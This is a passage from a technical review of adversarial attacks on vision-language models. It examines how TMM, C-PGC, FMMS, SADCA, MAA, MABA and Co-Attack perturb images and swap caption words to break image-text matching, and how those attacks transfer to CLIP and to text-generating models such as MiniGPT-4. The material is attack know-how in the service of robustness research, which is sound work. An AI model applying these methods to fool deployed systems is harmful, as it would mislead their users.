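The assumption about the decision has some support. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test on models that generate text about images, such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. The test correlates each sampled region's average attention before any attack with its sensitivity to perturbation. High-attention regions were effective places to attack.

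TMM's claim to transfer between models also depends on the assumption that they focus on the same parts of an image, which is weaker. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) presents attention maps from ten image encoders for one photograph, and the encoders focus on different parts of it. An attack guided by a surrogate's attention may therefore perturb regions that matter little to the target. One photograph can't establish how often this happens, and the paper studies large text-generating models, while most work with TMM uses retrieval models.

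### Replacing words and dividing the pixel budget

TMM also replaces words in the text. It uses the surrogate model's cross-attention between image and text to choose which words to replace, whereas BERT-Attack ranks words by their effect on the output. Like Co-Attack and SGA, TMM limits the number of words it can change.

Replacing the word most strongly linked to the image raises the risk of making a true caption false. In "a dog on the grass", that word is probably "dog" or "grass". Replacing "on" would be safer, but TMM is unlikely to select it because its link to the image is weak. Part of TMM's success on other models may therefore come from captions that no longer fit their images.

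In the image, TMM gives more of the perturbation budget to high-attention regions. Under the usual maximum norm, each pixel has its own limit, so leaving one pixel unchanged doesn't free any budget for another. An uneven division under this norm must therefore lower the limit in some regions, raise it in others, or take larger steps in some regions within a common limit.

The difference matters for comparisons with other attacks. Consider an invented image with 100 equal regions, 20 of which have high attention:

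| Limit in high-attention regions | Limit elsewhere | Average limit | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2/255 | 2/255 | 2/255 |
| 2/255 | 1/255 | 1.2/255 | 2/255 |
| 6/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 6/255 |

An attack that follows the middle row changes the image less than a uniform attack does, so a higher success rate would be impressive. An attack that follows the bottom row has the same average budget as a uniform attack with a limit of 2/255, but three times the maximum in the regions that matter most, which could explain its entire advantage.

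*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing* points out that when an attack keeps updating the same high-attention region, the rest of the image can continue to support the original meaning. For example, if an attack disturbs only a dog's head because the head gets most of the attention, the legs, tail and lead still suggest a dog. TMM reduces this risk to the extent that it also perturbs the other regions, though less strongly.

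### Blurring structure at a fixed budget

According to notes on the paper by Wang and colleagues, a structure loss then steers the perturbation towards blurring the structural features of the selected regions, which should make the altered image transfer better. Structure in an image generally means how neighbouring pixels relate to one another, as in edges, contours and textures.

An attack needs a separate loss to target image structure, because the limit on pixel changes doesn't distinguish between changes that preserve an edge and changes that remove it. For example, four neighbouring pixels might have the values 100, 100, 104 and 104, with each allowed to change by up to 2. Adding 2 to every pixel gives 102, 102, 106 and 106, which leaves the edge as sharp as before. Raising the left pair by 2 and lowering the right pair by 2 makes all four values 102, which removes the edge. Both changes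 use the whole pixel budget, but a loss that rewards damage to structure steers the attack towards the second.

Most outlines in a photograph are much stronger than this. With a budget of 2/255, an attack can reduce the difference across an edge by at most 4 steps, for example from 60 to 56, so the loss can't hide the dog from a human viewer. If the loss works, it probably does so by altering faint textures and changing how the network's early layers respond to edges. Different image encoders may respond to edges in similar ways, which would explain any improvement in transfer, but this example doesn't test that explanation.

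### Which vectors become orthogonal

The orthogonality loss pushes two vectors towards a right angle, as measured by their cosine similarity. Two sets of notes on the paper by Wang and colleagues differ on which vectors these are. In one, they are the fused representations of the different modalities. In the other, the added features are orthogonal to the modality-consistency features. The abstract states only that the encoded embeddings should contain more modality-discrepancy features.

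The two sets of notes agree if one takes the shared features to be whatever the image vector has in common with the text vector. Any image vector x can be split relative to a text vector y of length one:

$$x=(x\cdot y)\,y+r,\qquad r\cdot y=0$$

The image vector x can be split into a shared part, (x·y)y, which lies along the text vector y, and a remainder r. This split is elementary geometry, not TMM's own loss. Making x orthogonal to y removes the shared part and leaves only r, which is orthogonal to both the text vector and the shared part.

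The word "fused" is harder to explain. ALBEF's multimodal encoder outputs one vector for each word, with image content already mixed in, but no matching vectors for the image, so it doesn't supply an obvious pair of fused vectors, one for each modality. The most plausible reading is still that the loss sets an image-side vector at a right angle to a text-side vector, but the accounts don't specify at which stage of the network this happens.

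The stage at which the loss acts matters for transfer from ALBEF to CLIP. A loss on the embeddings before fusion lowers the cosine similarity that ALBEF uses to make its shortlist and that CLIP uses for every decision. A loss on the multimodal encoder's output mainly affects the matching score, which CLIP doesn't have. That loss could affect CLIP only if the resulting changes to the image also happened to disrupt CLIP's image encoder.

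### Unrelated or opposite: cosine 0 and cosine −1

Most attacks on image-text matching try to push an image as far as possible from its caption. At the limit, the two vectors point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. An orthogonality loss instead aims for a cosine of 0. Invented two-dimensional vectors of length one illustrate the difference. The correct caption, A, is (1, 0). A wrong caption, B, is (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees from A. The unaltered image is 20 degrees from A, on the same side as B.

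| Image embedding | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack: (0.94, 0.34) | 0.94 | 0.77 | A, correct |
| At a right angle to A: (0, 1) | 0 | 0.87 | B, wrong |
| At a right angle to A, other side: (0, −1) | 0 | −0.87 | A, correct |
| Opposite to A: (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.5 | B, wrong |

An image opposite to its caption always retrieves a wrong caption, because its cosine with the right one is −1, the lowest possible value. Orthogonality doesn't guarantee an error, because an image at a right angle to its caption retrieves a wrong one only if some other caption has a positive cosine with the image. At (0, −1), no other caption does, so the search still succeeds even though the image's cosine with its own caption is 0.

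The vectors also differ in content. In the formula above, the image at (0, 1) has lost its whole component along caption A, leaving only the remainder r. The image at (−1, 0) has no remainder and consists entirely of caption A's direction with its sign reversed. An attack that aims at −1 therefore reverses the shared content relative to the caption, while one that aims at 0 replaces it with other content. This is why orthogonality suits a method designed to add modality-discrepancy features.

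Aiming for a right angle also leaves the attacker more freedom than aiming for the opposite direction. In two dimensions, only two directions are at a right angle to the caption, but in ALBEF's 256-dimensional common space, they fill a 255-dimensional subspace, while only one direction is opposite. The right angle also requires less rotation. In the example, the image must rotate 70 degrees to reach (0, 1) and 160 degrees to reach (−1, 0). An attack that must also satisfy a structure loss within a tight pixel budget may therefore find the right angle easier to reach.

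Whether the attack stops at 90 degrees depends on the exact loss. Let θ be the angle between the image vector and the text vector. If the attack minimises cos θ, the slope is −sin θ, which is steepest at 90 degrees, so the attack passes the right angle and continues towards a cosine of −1. If it minimises cos² θ, the slope is −sin 2θ, which is zero at 90 degrees, so the attack settles there. Accounts of TMM report that it uses cosine similarity, which is consistent with both losses, but only a loss with its minimum at cos θ = 0, such as the squared version, is minimised by orthogonal vectors.

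The modality gap reduces how far the attack must turn an image vector to make it orthogonal to its caption. If training placed each image exactly on its caption, the attack would have to turn the vector by 90 degrees. At a cosine of 0.66, the upper limit for the average matched pair in the CLIP sample of Liang and colleagues, the two vectors are already 49 degrees apart, and another 41 degrees make them orthogonal. TMM can benefit from this geometry even though it isn't designed to change the gap. But a cosine of 0 has no special meaning when a model ranks candidates, because only the order of the scores matters. The image may have to turn much further if all the wrong candidates already have low scores, while a much smaller turn is enough if one of them scores close to the correct candidate.

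### How features that hardly matter can change the answer

According to the abstract, adding modality-discrepancy features harms vision-language models because the models rely on features that are aligned across modalities, and more discrepancy disrupts the representation they have learned. This effect isn't obvious, since by definition a model's decision depends little on modality-discrepancy features.

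Dual-encoder models scale every embedding to length one, so increasing one component shrinks the others. For example, an image vector with a shared component of 3 and an image-only component of 1 scales to (0.95, 0.32), and its cosine with a caption at (1, 0) is 0.95. If an attack raises the image-only component to 6 and leaves the shared component at 3, the scaled vector becomes (0.45, 0.89) and the cosine falls to 0.45.

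If no caption has a component in the image-only direction, this dilution can harm retrieval when the image is a candidate but not when it is the query, as in the constructed example for the modality gap. To make the image retrieve a wrong caption, the added features would have to resemble something in that caption, so they would no longer be pure modality-discrepancy features.

This rule doesn't apply to fusion models. A fusion model's multimodal encoder compares individual words with individual image regions and passes the result through several non-linear layers, so image-only content can draw attention away from the dog or disturb the matching score in other ways. The abstract's explanation is therefore more convincing for ALBEF and similar models than for text retrieval with CLIP.

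The limits on how much each pixel can change and how many words can change determine what a person can see, whichever features the attack disturbs. According to the notes on the paper by Wang and colleagues, modality-discrepancy features also make the attack harder to notice because the model barely depends on them, but this doesn't follow. If a change makes the model fail, it affects something the model depends on.

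### Does one component give transfer and the other strength?

The abstract credits the attack's two components with separate effects. An experiment could test this claim by comparing four versions of the attack: one with neither component, two with one component each, and one with both. It would need to measure each version's success rate on the surrogate and on other models. If the claim is right, disturbing the shared features should narrow the difference in success rate between the surrogate and the targets, and adding discrepancy features should raise the success rate even on the surrogate.

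Attacks on the surrogate model have little room for improvement. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-ran TMM and SGA in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. With a pixel budget of 8/255, both attacks fooled ALBEF in more than 97% of the searches it had answered correctly. At rates this high, a component that makes the attack stronger can show its effect only on the target models, where it looks the same as better transfer. A test at a smaller budget, where attacks still often fail on the surrogate, would distinguish added strength from better transfer much more clearly.

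The published headline result also doesn't confirm that each component plays the role the abstract gives it in explaining the design. The result is an average gain for the whole attack. It supports the design as a whole, but it could be the same if the word substitutions or the uneven pixel budget produced most of the improvement and the orthogonality loss very little.

The components' effects also overlap, so they probably can't be separated cleanly. The orthogonality loss lowers the cosine between image and caption, which reduces the weight of the shared content. The attention-directed perturbation also reduces that weight, leaving unshared content as a larger part of the representation. Removing one component may therefore understate the effect it has on its own, because the other still produces part of that effect.

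### The experiments and the average gain of 20.47%

For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues computed the perturbations on ALBEF and tested them on six other models. The models named in connection with the paper are CLIP, TCL, BLIP, METER, X-VLM and ViLT. Only CLIP is a dual-encoder model. TCL, BLIP, METER and X-VLM use cross-attention between image and text, as ALBEF does. ViLT processes words and image patches together in a single network from the first layer.

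This selection of targets favours an attack guided by cross-attention. Five of the six models, like the surrogate, let image and text interact before producing an output, so the average over all six can be high even if the attack is much weaker against models that process the two separately. In the re-run by Yu and colleagues, however, TMM beat SGA on both versions of CLIP and lost to it on TCL, the opposite of what the architectures would suggest.

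The experiments used images from Flickr30K and MSCOCO and covered three tasks: retrieval between images and captions, visual entailment (deciding whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither), and visual grounding (locating the part of an image that a phrase describes). Success on all three would show that the perturbation damages something more general than the ranking of captions.

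Changed words cause the most trouble in visual entailment. If an image shows a dog in a garden and the sentence is "A dog is outside", the image supports the sentence. If the attack replaces "dog" with "cat", the correct answer becomes contradiction. A model that gives this answer is right, but scoring it against the original label would count the attack as successful. Having people evaluate the altered sentences, or reporting a separate result for altered images with unchanged text, would show how much this matters.

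According to the abstract, TMM exceeds the comparison attacks in transferable attack ability by 20.47% on average. The notes describe this as a gain in attack success rate, which could be either in percentage points or relative to the other attacks' rate. If the comparison attacks succeed in 40% of cases, a gain of 20.47 percentage points gives 60.47%, while a relative gain of 20.47% gives 48.19%.

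An average over several comparison attacks also doesn't show how TMM does against the best of them. In a hypothetical case where TMM succeeds 60% of the time and three comparison attacks succeed 25%, 40% and 55% of the time, TMM's average gain is 20 percentage points, but its lead over the strongest attack is only 5. The most relevant comparisons are with Co-Attack and SGA, the two multimodal attacks that Wang and colleagues criticize. Because Co-Attack was designed for the white-box setting, beating it in a transfer test is much less of an achievement than beating SGA.

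It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from text. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, changing a single word had a large effect on CLIP. TMM uses the image to help select words, so better word choice could raise its success rate on other models even if its pixel perturbation transferred no better than before.

### Trials on text-generating models

The abstract also reports trials on MiniGPT-4 and Otter, two open models from 2023 that answer questions about images in free text. The notes on the paper by Wang and colleagues list GPT-4 and BLIP-2 instead, but the abstract is the better authority. MiniGPT-4 takes its image-processing part from BLIP-2, which may explain the confusion. The difference matters because GPT-4 is a closed commercial model, while anyone can download and inspect MiniGPT-4.

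These trials test transfer between models that differ more than ALBEF and TCL do. A text-generating model doesn't rank a list of captions, so an attack has to change the description or answer itself, rather than just move a wrong caption above the correct one. Success is also harder to judge, because the model can word a correct answer in many ways and can make mistakes on unaltered images. The notes present the result as a preliminary demonstration. The general 20.47% figure therefore shouldn't be read as a success rate on MiniGPT-4 or Otter, and results on two models from 2023 can't establish how newer ones would respond.

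### What an attacker needs

TMM needs a surrogate with cross-attention, because the attention scores determine which words it replaces and where it concentrates its allowed pixel changes. ALBEF and TCL have cross-attention. CLIP has attention inside its text encoder and, in the transformer version, inside its image encoder, but no layer that computes attention between words and image regions. Yu and colleagues nevertheless list results for TMM with both versions of CLIP as surrogates, so an adapted form of the attack must be possible. Any such form has to find the decisive regions in another way, for instance from the gradient of the similarity between image and caption, and the argument that attention picks out the same content in different models then no longer applies.

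The attacker also needs a caption that fits the image. In a retrieval test, every image comes with several captions, but someone altering a photograph on a website may not know which text the target system will compare it with. Since the caption determines which features count as shared, a poor guess directs the attack to the wrong regions. For example, if the caption describes a dog, TMM concentrates on the dog, and a search for "wooden fence" may still find the photograph. The complete attack also assumes that the attacker can alter the text as well as the image, but a person who uploads a photograph usually can't change the queries other people type.

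Fang and colleagues also object that TMM computes a new perturbation for every image-text pair, so an attacker who wants to disturb a million photographs has to run the optimisation a million times. The objection applies equally to Co-Attack and SGA.

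## Other attacks that push image and text representations apart

TMM is one of several attacks that try to break the match between an image and its caption. Co-Attack and SGA mainly drive the two embeddings apart. Several newer attacks also draw the altered image towards captions that belong to other images, which is closer to what makes a search fail. Ablations of the C-PGC attack support this second approach, but its measured benefit elsewhere is small or hard to separate from other changes.

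### Push, pull and the modality gap

Let x′ be the embedding of the altered image, P the embeddings of its own captions and N the embeddings of captions that belong to other images. The attacker looks for pixel changes within the budget that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x')=\sum_{y\in P}x'\cdot y\;-\;\lambda\sum_{z\in N}x'\cdot z$$

The first sum pushes the image away from its own captions, and the second, weighted by λ, pulls it towards the false ones. When λ = 0, the attack only pushes the image away. The attack chooses a replacement word using the same formula with the roles of image and text swapped.

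The pull matters because a search compares scores. With one true caption, one false caption and λ = 1, the loss is below zero exactly when the image ranks the false caption first. A loss that only repels isn't tied to the ranking in this way. By that measure, the outward push on image A in the constructed example with four vectors would be a large success, although the image still retrieved caption A. The loss with a pull drops only from 0.36 to 0.11 there, and no movement along the gap alone can take it below zero.

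An attack can also mismatch every image-caption pair without changing the modality gap. If it swaps the embeddings of images A and B in the same example, all four searches fail, and the distance between each image and its caption grows from 1.60 to 1.81. But the mean image embedding and the mean caption embedding don't change, so the gap is still 1.6. A greater distance within pairs therefore isn't evidence of a wider gap.

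### C-PGC: one perturbation for every image

Fang and colleagues' C-PGC attack computes one pattern of pixel changes for all images and one replacement word for all captions. A generator network turns fixed random noise into the pattern. During training, cross-attention layers also give the generator the average embedding of the current image's captions. For retrieval, the generator trains on 30,000 images outside the test set.

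The training loss is the contrastive loss of vision-language models with its goal reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL}=\log\frac{\sum_{y\in P}e^{x'\cdot y/\tau}}{\sum_{y\in P}e^{x'\cdot y/\tau}+\sum_{z\in N}e^{x'\cdot z/\tau}}$$

C-PGC trains its generator to lower a fraction of the kind that models such as CLIP are trained to raise. It also sums over several resized and noisy copies of each image. A second loss, weighted at 0.1, pushes the altered image's embedding away from the original image's embedding in any direction.

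The reversed loss, like the loss that trains CLIP, does not change if the cosine similarity of every caption falls by the same amount, so it does not reward the generator for pushing all images equally far along the gap.

The ablation uses ALBEF as the surrogate and Flickr30K as the data set. The figures are attack success rates in percent for text retrieval at R@1.

| Version of C-PGC | ALBEF (surrogate) | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
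|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.13 | 62.11 | 43.10 | 54.40 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 76.46 | 34.99 | 42.98 | 46.11 |
| Without the distance from the original image | 79.54 | 56.52 | 39.78 | 52.20 |
| Without cross-attention in the generator | 85.18 | 45.76 | 39.29 | 47.15 |

The contrastive loss adds 27 percentage points on TCL but almost nothing on the transformer version of CLIP. The replaced word may account for most of the effect there, as it did in the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

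Fang and colleagues also replaced the contrastive loss with plain repulsion, which is the most direct test of the pull. With the second loss in place, lowering the cosine between an image and its captions gave 65.20% on ALBEF and 36.13% on TCL, compared with 90.13% and 62.11% for the contrastive version. Maximising the squared distance instead gave 81.09% and 48.76%. The two forms of repulsion should favour the same images when vectors have length one. If the embeddings had length one in this test, the difference between the two repulsion results must come from how the losses are scaled and optimised, which may also explain some of the contrastive loss's lead.

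The universal word changes the meaning of captions fairly little. In two published examples computed on ALBEF, it appears to be "luckily", replacing "safely" in one caption and "currently" in the other, and both captions remain roughly true. Over 5,000 sentences, C-PGC's altered captions scored 0.875 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and SGA's scored 0.852, where 1 would be a perfect match. The pixel changes are larger than usual, with a budget of 12/255. At 4/255 the attack loses much of its effect, because a pattern that faint can't carry enough information to work on every image.

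Fang and colleagues come closest to measuring what happens to the embeddings. They computed the relative increase in distance between image and caption for 5,000 pairs from Flickr30K. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the average increase was 8.83 on ALBEF, 14.95 on TCL and 3.42 on the transformer version of CLIP. These figures are presumably percentages, since unit vectors can't be more than 2 apart.

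Larger increases in distance did not consistently go with higher success rates. Pairs moved further apart on TCL than on ALBEF, although the attack fooled ALBEF much more often. On CLIP, the distance changed by 3.42% and the attack succeeded 43.10% of the time. This is consistent with an attack that reorders captions rather than moving all images far from the text region. The distance measure can't confirm this, because it combines movement along the gap with movement in other directions. Comparing the mean embeddings before and after the attack would separate the two.

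### Which false captions should attract the image

C-PGC draws a batch of caption sets at random and pulls the image towards the set furthest from the image's original embedding. Choosing the target set at random instead lowers the attack's success rate from 90.13% to 61.87% on ALBEF and from 62.11% to 43.69% on TCL, but hardly changes it on the convolutional CLIP. On ALBEF, the random version does worse than the version without a contrastive loss.

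For attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image, distant captions seem to be a poor choice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, present SADCA, which pulls each image towards 20 false captions with λ = 0.2. They compared four ways of choosing the false examples, with the convolutional CLIP as the surrogate. These are the success rates for text retrieval:

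| False examples | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the true one | 44.00 | 49.43 | 74.11 |
| Least similar | 41.81 | 47.84 | 73.13 |
| Intermediate | 44.53 | 50.16 | 75.58 |
| Random | 45.15 | 51.42 | 75.71 |

Li and colleagues conclude that random selection works best because it gives the most diverse examples, and that the least similar examples give weak gradients. But the differences are small, and in image retrieval, examples of intermediate similarity did slightly better than random ones on ALBEF and CLIP.

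The two results need not conflict. An attack on a single image can use whichever false captions are close enough to reach. A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of images, and if each image has random targets, the directions toward those targets may largely cancel out. Caption sets that are far from most images could recur during training and give the perturbation a more consistent direction. Neither paper tests this explanation.

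A third option is to use the target model's output to guide the choice of false partners. FMMS, the attack in *Feedback-based Modal Mutual Search for Attacking Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, alters the caption, then the image, then the caption again, each time moving the representation away from its true partner and towards a false one. If the altered pair doesn't fool the target, FMMS picks new false partners and tries again, for up to ten rounds. In its Top-N version, it picks them from the target's highest-ranked results. These are the wrong results closest to ranking first, so the image's representation should need the smallest movement to reach them.

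FMMS is therefore not purely a transfer attack, because it needs outputs from the target model. When attacks were transferred from ALBEF to TCL at a budget of 2/255, SGA succeeded in 45.42% of text searches. FMMS reached 65.23% when it drew false partners from the whole data set and 67.97% when it used the target's ranking, so the ranking added less than three points. The other gain of about 20 points over SGA comes from the pull and the repeated attempts together, and the published comparisons don't separate their effects. An attacker who can try up to ten times and stop at the first success would do better even with the same loss.

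In image retrieval, the gain over SGA was much smaller, from 55.25% to 58.88%. The FMMS paper attributes this to word substitutions, which can't be improved gradually as pixel changes can. The stopping rule may also contribute. As written, the algorithm stops once either the image fails to retrieve its caption or the caption fails to retrieve its image, so a pair that already fails in text retrieval gets no further rounds aimed at image retrieval.

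### How much the pull adds

*Adversarial Example Transfer Method for Vision-Language Pre-Training Models* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest separate figure for the effect of a pull towards mismatched images and captions in an attack that computes a perturbation for each image. The method extends SA-AET, an existing attack that samples images from a triangle formed by the original image and two successive altered versions. It adds the pull and a second component, CFSA, which drives the features of the altered pair away from those of the original pair across several layers of the fusion model's multimodal encoder.

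The second stage runs only if the altered pair still has a similarity above a threshold, which happened for 63% of samples. That reduced the average time per sample from 180 to 132 milliseconds without lowering the success rate. From ALBEF to TCL on Flickr30K, the success rates at R@1 were as follows:

| Version | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 49.00 | 57.71 |
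| Pull towards mismatched examples | 51.23 | 59.33 |
| Attack inside the multimodal encoder | 50.36 | 59.45 |
| Both | 54.58 | 59.61 |

The pull alone adds 2.23 points in text retrieval and 1.62 in image retrieval. With 1,000 test images, the text retrieval gain amounts to about twenty searches. A single rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points at this sample size, although a comparison on the same images is more precise. Averaged over all models, the complete method beats SA-AET by only 1.03% on Flickr30K and 0.68% on MSCOCO.

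Pei and colleagues say mismatched examples help because they prevent the model from adjusting its feature weights to restore the match after a slight perturbation. But a trained model's parameters don't change while it answers a query, so at most this could refer to attention weights, which CLIP doesn't compute between words and image regions. The link between the pull and the ranking explains the benefit more simply.

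SADCA combines its pull with more changes than the other attacks do. It alternates between updating the caption and the image for five rounds, so that each update uses the latest version of the other. It also randomly crops and alters the image, and joins captions in pairs. Li and colleagues report that the pull, the alternation and the augmentation each improve transfer, that alternating works better than taking the same number of steps against fixed partners, and that small values of λ work best.

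The weights in these losses affect how much each one rewards movement along the gap. When FMMS and the method of Pei and colleagues alter the image, both use a loss that compares the summed scores of equal numbers of true and false captions. If every caption's score falls by the same amount, the changes in the two sums cancel and the loss stays the same.

SADCA's weights are less balanced. For an image with five captions, its loss contains 15 push terms, from the five original captions and ten joined pairs of altered ones. The 20 false captions each appear twice with a weight of 0.2, for a total pull of 8. Lowering all scores equally therefore still improves the loss, but by a little less than half as much as under pure repulsion. This gives SADCA's loss some incentive to push images outwards along the gap, while the other two losses provide almost none once the false captions score as high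 as the true ones. These incentives are inferred from the losses, and the success rates don't show where the embeddings went.

### MAA: repulsion in every layer

*MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025) uses only repulsion but applies it in more places. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the altered and original images' representations after each self-attention module or, in convolutional networks, after each residual block (a small group of layers). Early layers respond to local details such as edges and textures, which different models tend to process in similar ways. A separate term lowers the similarity between the final image embedding and the caption's.

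MAA computes these losses on enlarged and cropped versions of the image. A vision transformer cuts its input into a fixed grid of patches, so a detail on the border between two patches is split between them. MAA enlarges the image by a factor of 1.25 to 2 and slides a window across it, with some shifts smaller than a patch, so that the patch borders fall in different places each time.

The ablation uses a CLIP model with a transformer image encoder as the surrogate and a budget of 4/255. The figures are again success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30K:

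| Version of MAA | Larger CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 54.36 | 72.23 | 32.45 | 41.42 |
| Without the layer-by-layer loss | 45.02 | 57.81 | 27.63 | 32.77 |
| Without enlarging and cropping | 25.47 | 38.83 | 12.62 | 13.91 |

Most of the transfer comes from the enlarged crops. Without them, MAA falls below SGA, which reached 14.86% on ALBEF and 16.26% on TCL under the same conditions. Repulsion in every layer is therefore not enough on its own to make a perturbation transfer well, though it adds 5 to 14 points when the crops are also used.

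The image-text term lowers the similarity of individual pairs, although Zhang and colleagues write that it serves to "widen the modality gap". No version in the ablation omits only this term, so its contribution and its effect on the gap are unknown.

Pure repulsion from the captions favours moving an image outwards along the gap, but MAA also pushes the image away from its original embedding, which lies on the image side. These two pushes can conflict. With equal weights at the final layer, the best position for image A in the four-vector example would be (−1, 0, 0), halfway across the gap towards the text. To get there, the image would first move away from the text region and then towards it, so a small perturbation budget could leave it either farther from the text than it started or closer.

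MAA also has little effect on models that generate text. Zhang and colleagues had MiniGPT-4 describe altered and unaltered images and measured how similar the descriptions were. The similarity score was 0.793 under MAA and 0.804 under the strongest earlier attack, while unrelated descriptions scored 0.406. They attribute the small effect to differences in architecture, data and training between CLIP and the large models.

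### MABA: a stand-in for the alignment module of large models

A large vision-language model usually has a visual encoder, often taken from CLIP, that turns the image into vectors, an adapter that converts these vectors into a form a language model can process alongside words, and the language model itself, which writes the answer. Attacks computed on CLIP alone target the encoder without accounting for the adapter. *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents the Modality Alignment Breaking Attack (MABA), which targets both the encoder and the adapter. MABA changes only the image and never queries the target model.

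MABA's basic objective is again only to lower the cosine similarity between the altered image and a reference caption in the surrogate model. It adds a module that suppresses the features that distinguish one image from another. The module builds on earlier research showing that the deeper layers of a vision transformer smooth out differences between patches and keep mainly what the patches have in common. In a simplified example, suppose four patches have the values 5, 5, 9 and 5 for some feature. Their average is 6, so they differ from it by −1, −1, 3 and −1, and the third patch stands out. MABA extracts these differences, uses singular value decomposition (a method that finds the main directions of variation in a set of vectors) to identify their strongest components, and optimises the perturbation to weaken those components.

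The adapter is harder to imitate, because it depends on both the visual encoder and the language model, and the attacker knows neither. MABA trains a substitute, a projector, on the surrogate's image and text embeddings. The training maximises mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an image embedding a and a text embedding b, it can be written as

$$I(a,b)=\sup_{m}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[m(a,b)\big]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[e^{m(a,\tilde b)}\big]\Big\}$$

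Here the function m scores pairs, and b̃ is a text drawn independently of the image. The expression is large when m gives high scores to matched pairs and low scores to random ones, so the projector learns from the same contrast between true and false pairs that C-PGC uses to attack the model. The perturbation then has to disrupt the relationship captured by the projector as well as the visual features. It is less certain whether this imitates a real adapter, because the projector learns which images and texts belong together in CLIP, while a real adapter learns to produce input that one particular language model can use.

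Li and colleagues report an average fall of 58.37% in captioning metrics and of 31.63% in accuracy on questions about images. Captioning metrics score how closely a text resembles a reference, so the first figure is not the share of captions that were wrong. The average can fall because some captions become entirely wrong or because many become vaguer. The ablation studies they highlight examine how the target's size, the modules its developers trained and its general capability affect robustness, not how much the suppression module and the projector each contribute.

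Neither figure shows whether MABA moves images across the modality gap, although its basic objective, like all purely repulsive objectives, favours moving them away from the text region in the surrogate model.

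## Attacks that keep image and text matched while the perturbation is computed

Attack papers use "cross-modal consistency" and similar phrases for two different ideas. The first is coordinating the changes to the image and the text so that they don't cancel out. The second, alignment-preserving augmentation, is varying the image and its captions during the optimisation while keeping them matched, for instance by resizing the image or adding more correct captions. In both cases the finished pair is still mismatched, since that is the purpose of the attack. Co-Attack (2022) introduced the coordination, SGA (2023) added the augmentation, and three attacks from 2024 built on SGA.

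### Co-Attack and perturbations that cancel

Zhang and colleagues designed Co-Attack because two perturbations that each work alone can fail when combined. In their visual entailment example, perturbing only the image changed ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". Perturbing both the image and the sentence, but independently, left the answer correct.

A fusion model turns the image and the text into one joint embedding. Suppose the change to the image shifts this embedding by a vector a, and the change to the text shifts it by b. If the shifts simply add up, which is only roughly true of a non-linear network, the length of the total shift depends on the angle β between them:

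$$\|a+b\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2+2\,\|a\|\,\|b\|\cos\beta$$

The sum of the two shifts is longest when they point the same way. In a dual-encoder model, the shifts should point in opposite directions, because the image and text have separate embeddings and the attacker wants them far apart. If both embeddings move by the same vector, the distance between them doesn't change.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the angle matters. In both rows, the word substitution produces the same shift and the image shift has length 3. For the last column, the two embeddings start at the same point.

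| Image shift | Text shift | Angle | Total shift, fusion model | Distance apart, dual-encoder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (−2, 1) | 153° | 1.41 | 5.10 |
| (−2.4, 1.8) | (−2, 1) | 10° | 5.22 | 0.89 |

In the first row, the two changes together move the fusion model's embedding less than either does alone. The same two changes would work very well against a dual-encoder model, so Co-Attack needs a different loss for each type of model.

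It changes the text first, because word substitutions are hard to optimise towards a set goal. The pixels then adapt to the altered text. Let v and t be the original image and text, v′ and t′ the altered ones, m the output of the fusion model's multimodal encoder, and D a measure of how much two outputs differ. The image perturbation maximises

$$D\big(m(v',t'),\,m(v,t')\big)+\alpha\,D\big(m(v',t'),\,m(v,t)\big)$$

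The first term is the shift that the image perturbation adds once the text has changed. The second is the total shift away from the original pair, and it penalises cancellation. For CLIP, the first term instead compares the altered image's embedding with the original image's, and the second compares it with the altered text's. Zhang and colleagues set α to 3. Any value above zero made the attack stronger, and values from 1 to 5 gave similar results.

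They also measured the angles on SNLI-VE, a visual entailment data set. With independent perturbations, the angles in ALBEF's joint embedding ranged from 0 to 180 degrees, whereas with Co-Attack they were mainly between 0 and 90. The geometry therefore describes what happens in a real model, at least on average.

The success rates below are percentages from attacks with full access to the model. The retrieval figures are for finding a caption at R@1.

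| Model and test | Image only | Both, independently | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, visual entailment | 77.30 | 70.57 | 79.27 |
| TCL, visual entailment | 72.47 | 66.46 | 76.43 |
| ALBEF, Flickr30K | 66.10 | 65.70 | 70.60 |
| ALBEF, MSCOCO | 54.30 | 60.54 | 58.84 |
| CLIP (transformer), Flickr30K | 56.20 | 64.00 | 73.80 |
| CLIP (transformer), MSCOCO | 41.44 | 46.34 | 50.98 |

Visual entailment gives the best evidence of cancellation. Adding an independent text perturbation to the image perturbation lowered the success rate by 6 to 7 points, even though the test counts any answer other than "entailment" as a success, including when the new word has made the sentence false. Coordinating the two perturbations raised the success rate above that of the image perturbation alone. On MSCOCO, however, Co-Attack did slightly worse against ALBEF than the independent attack, despite the paper's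 statement that it outperforms every baseline.

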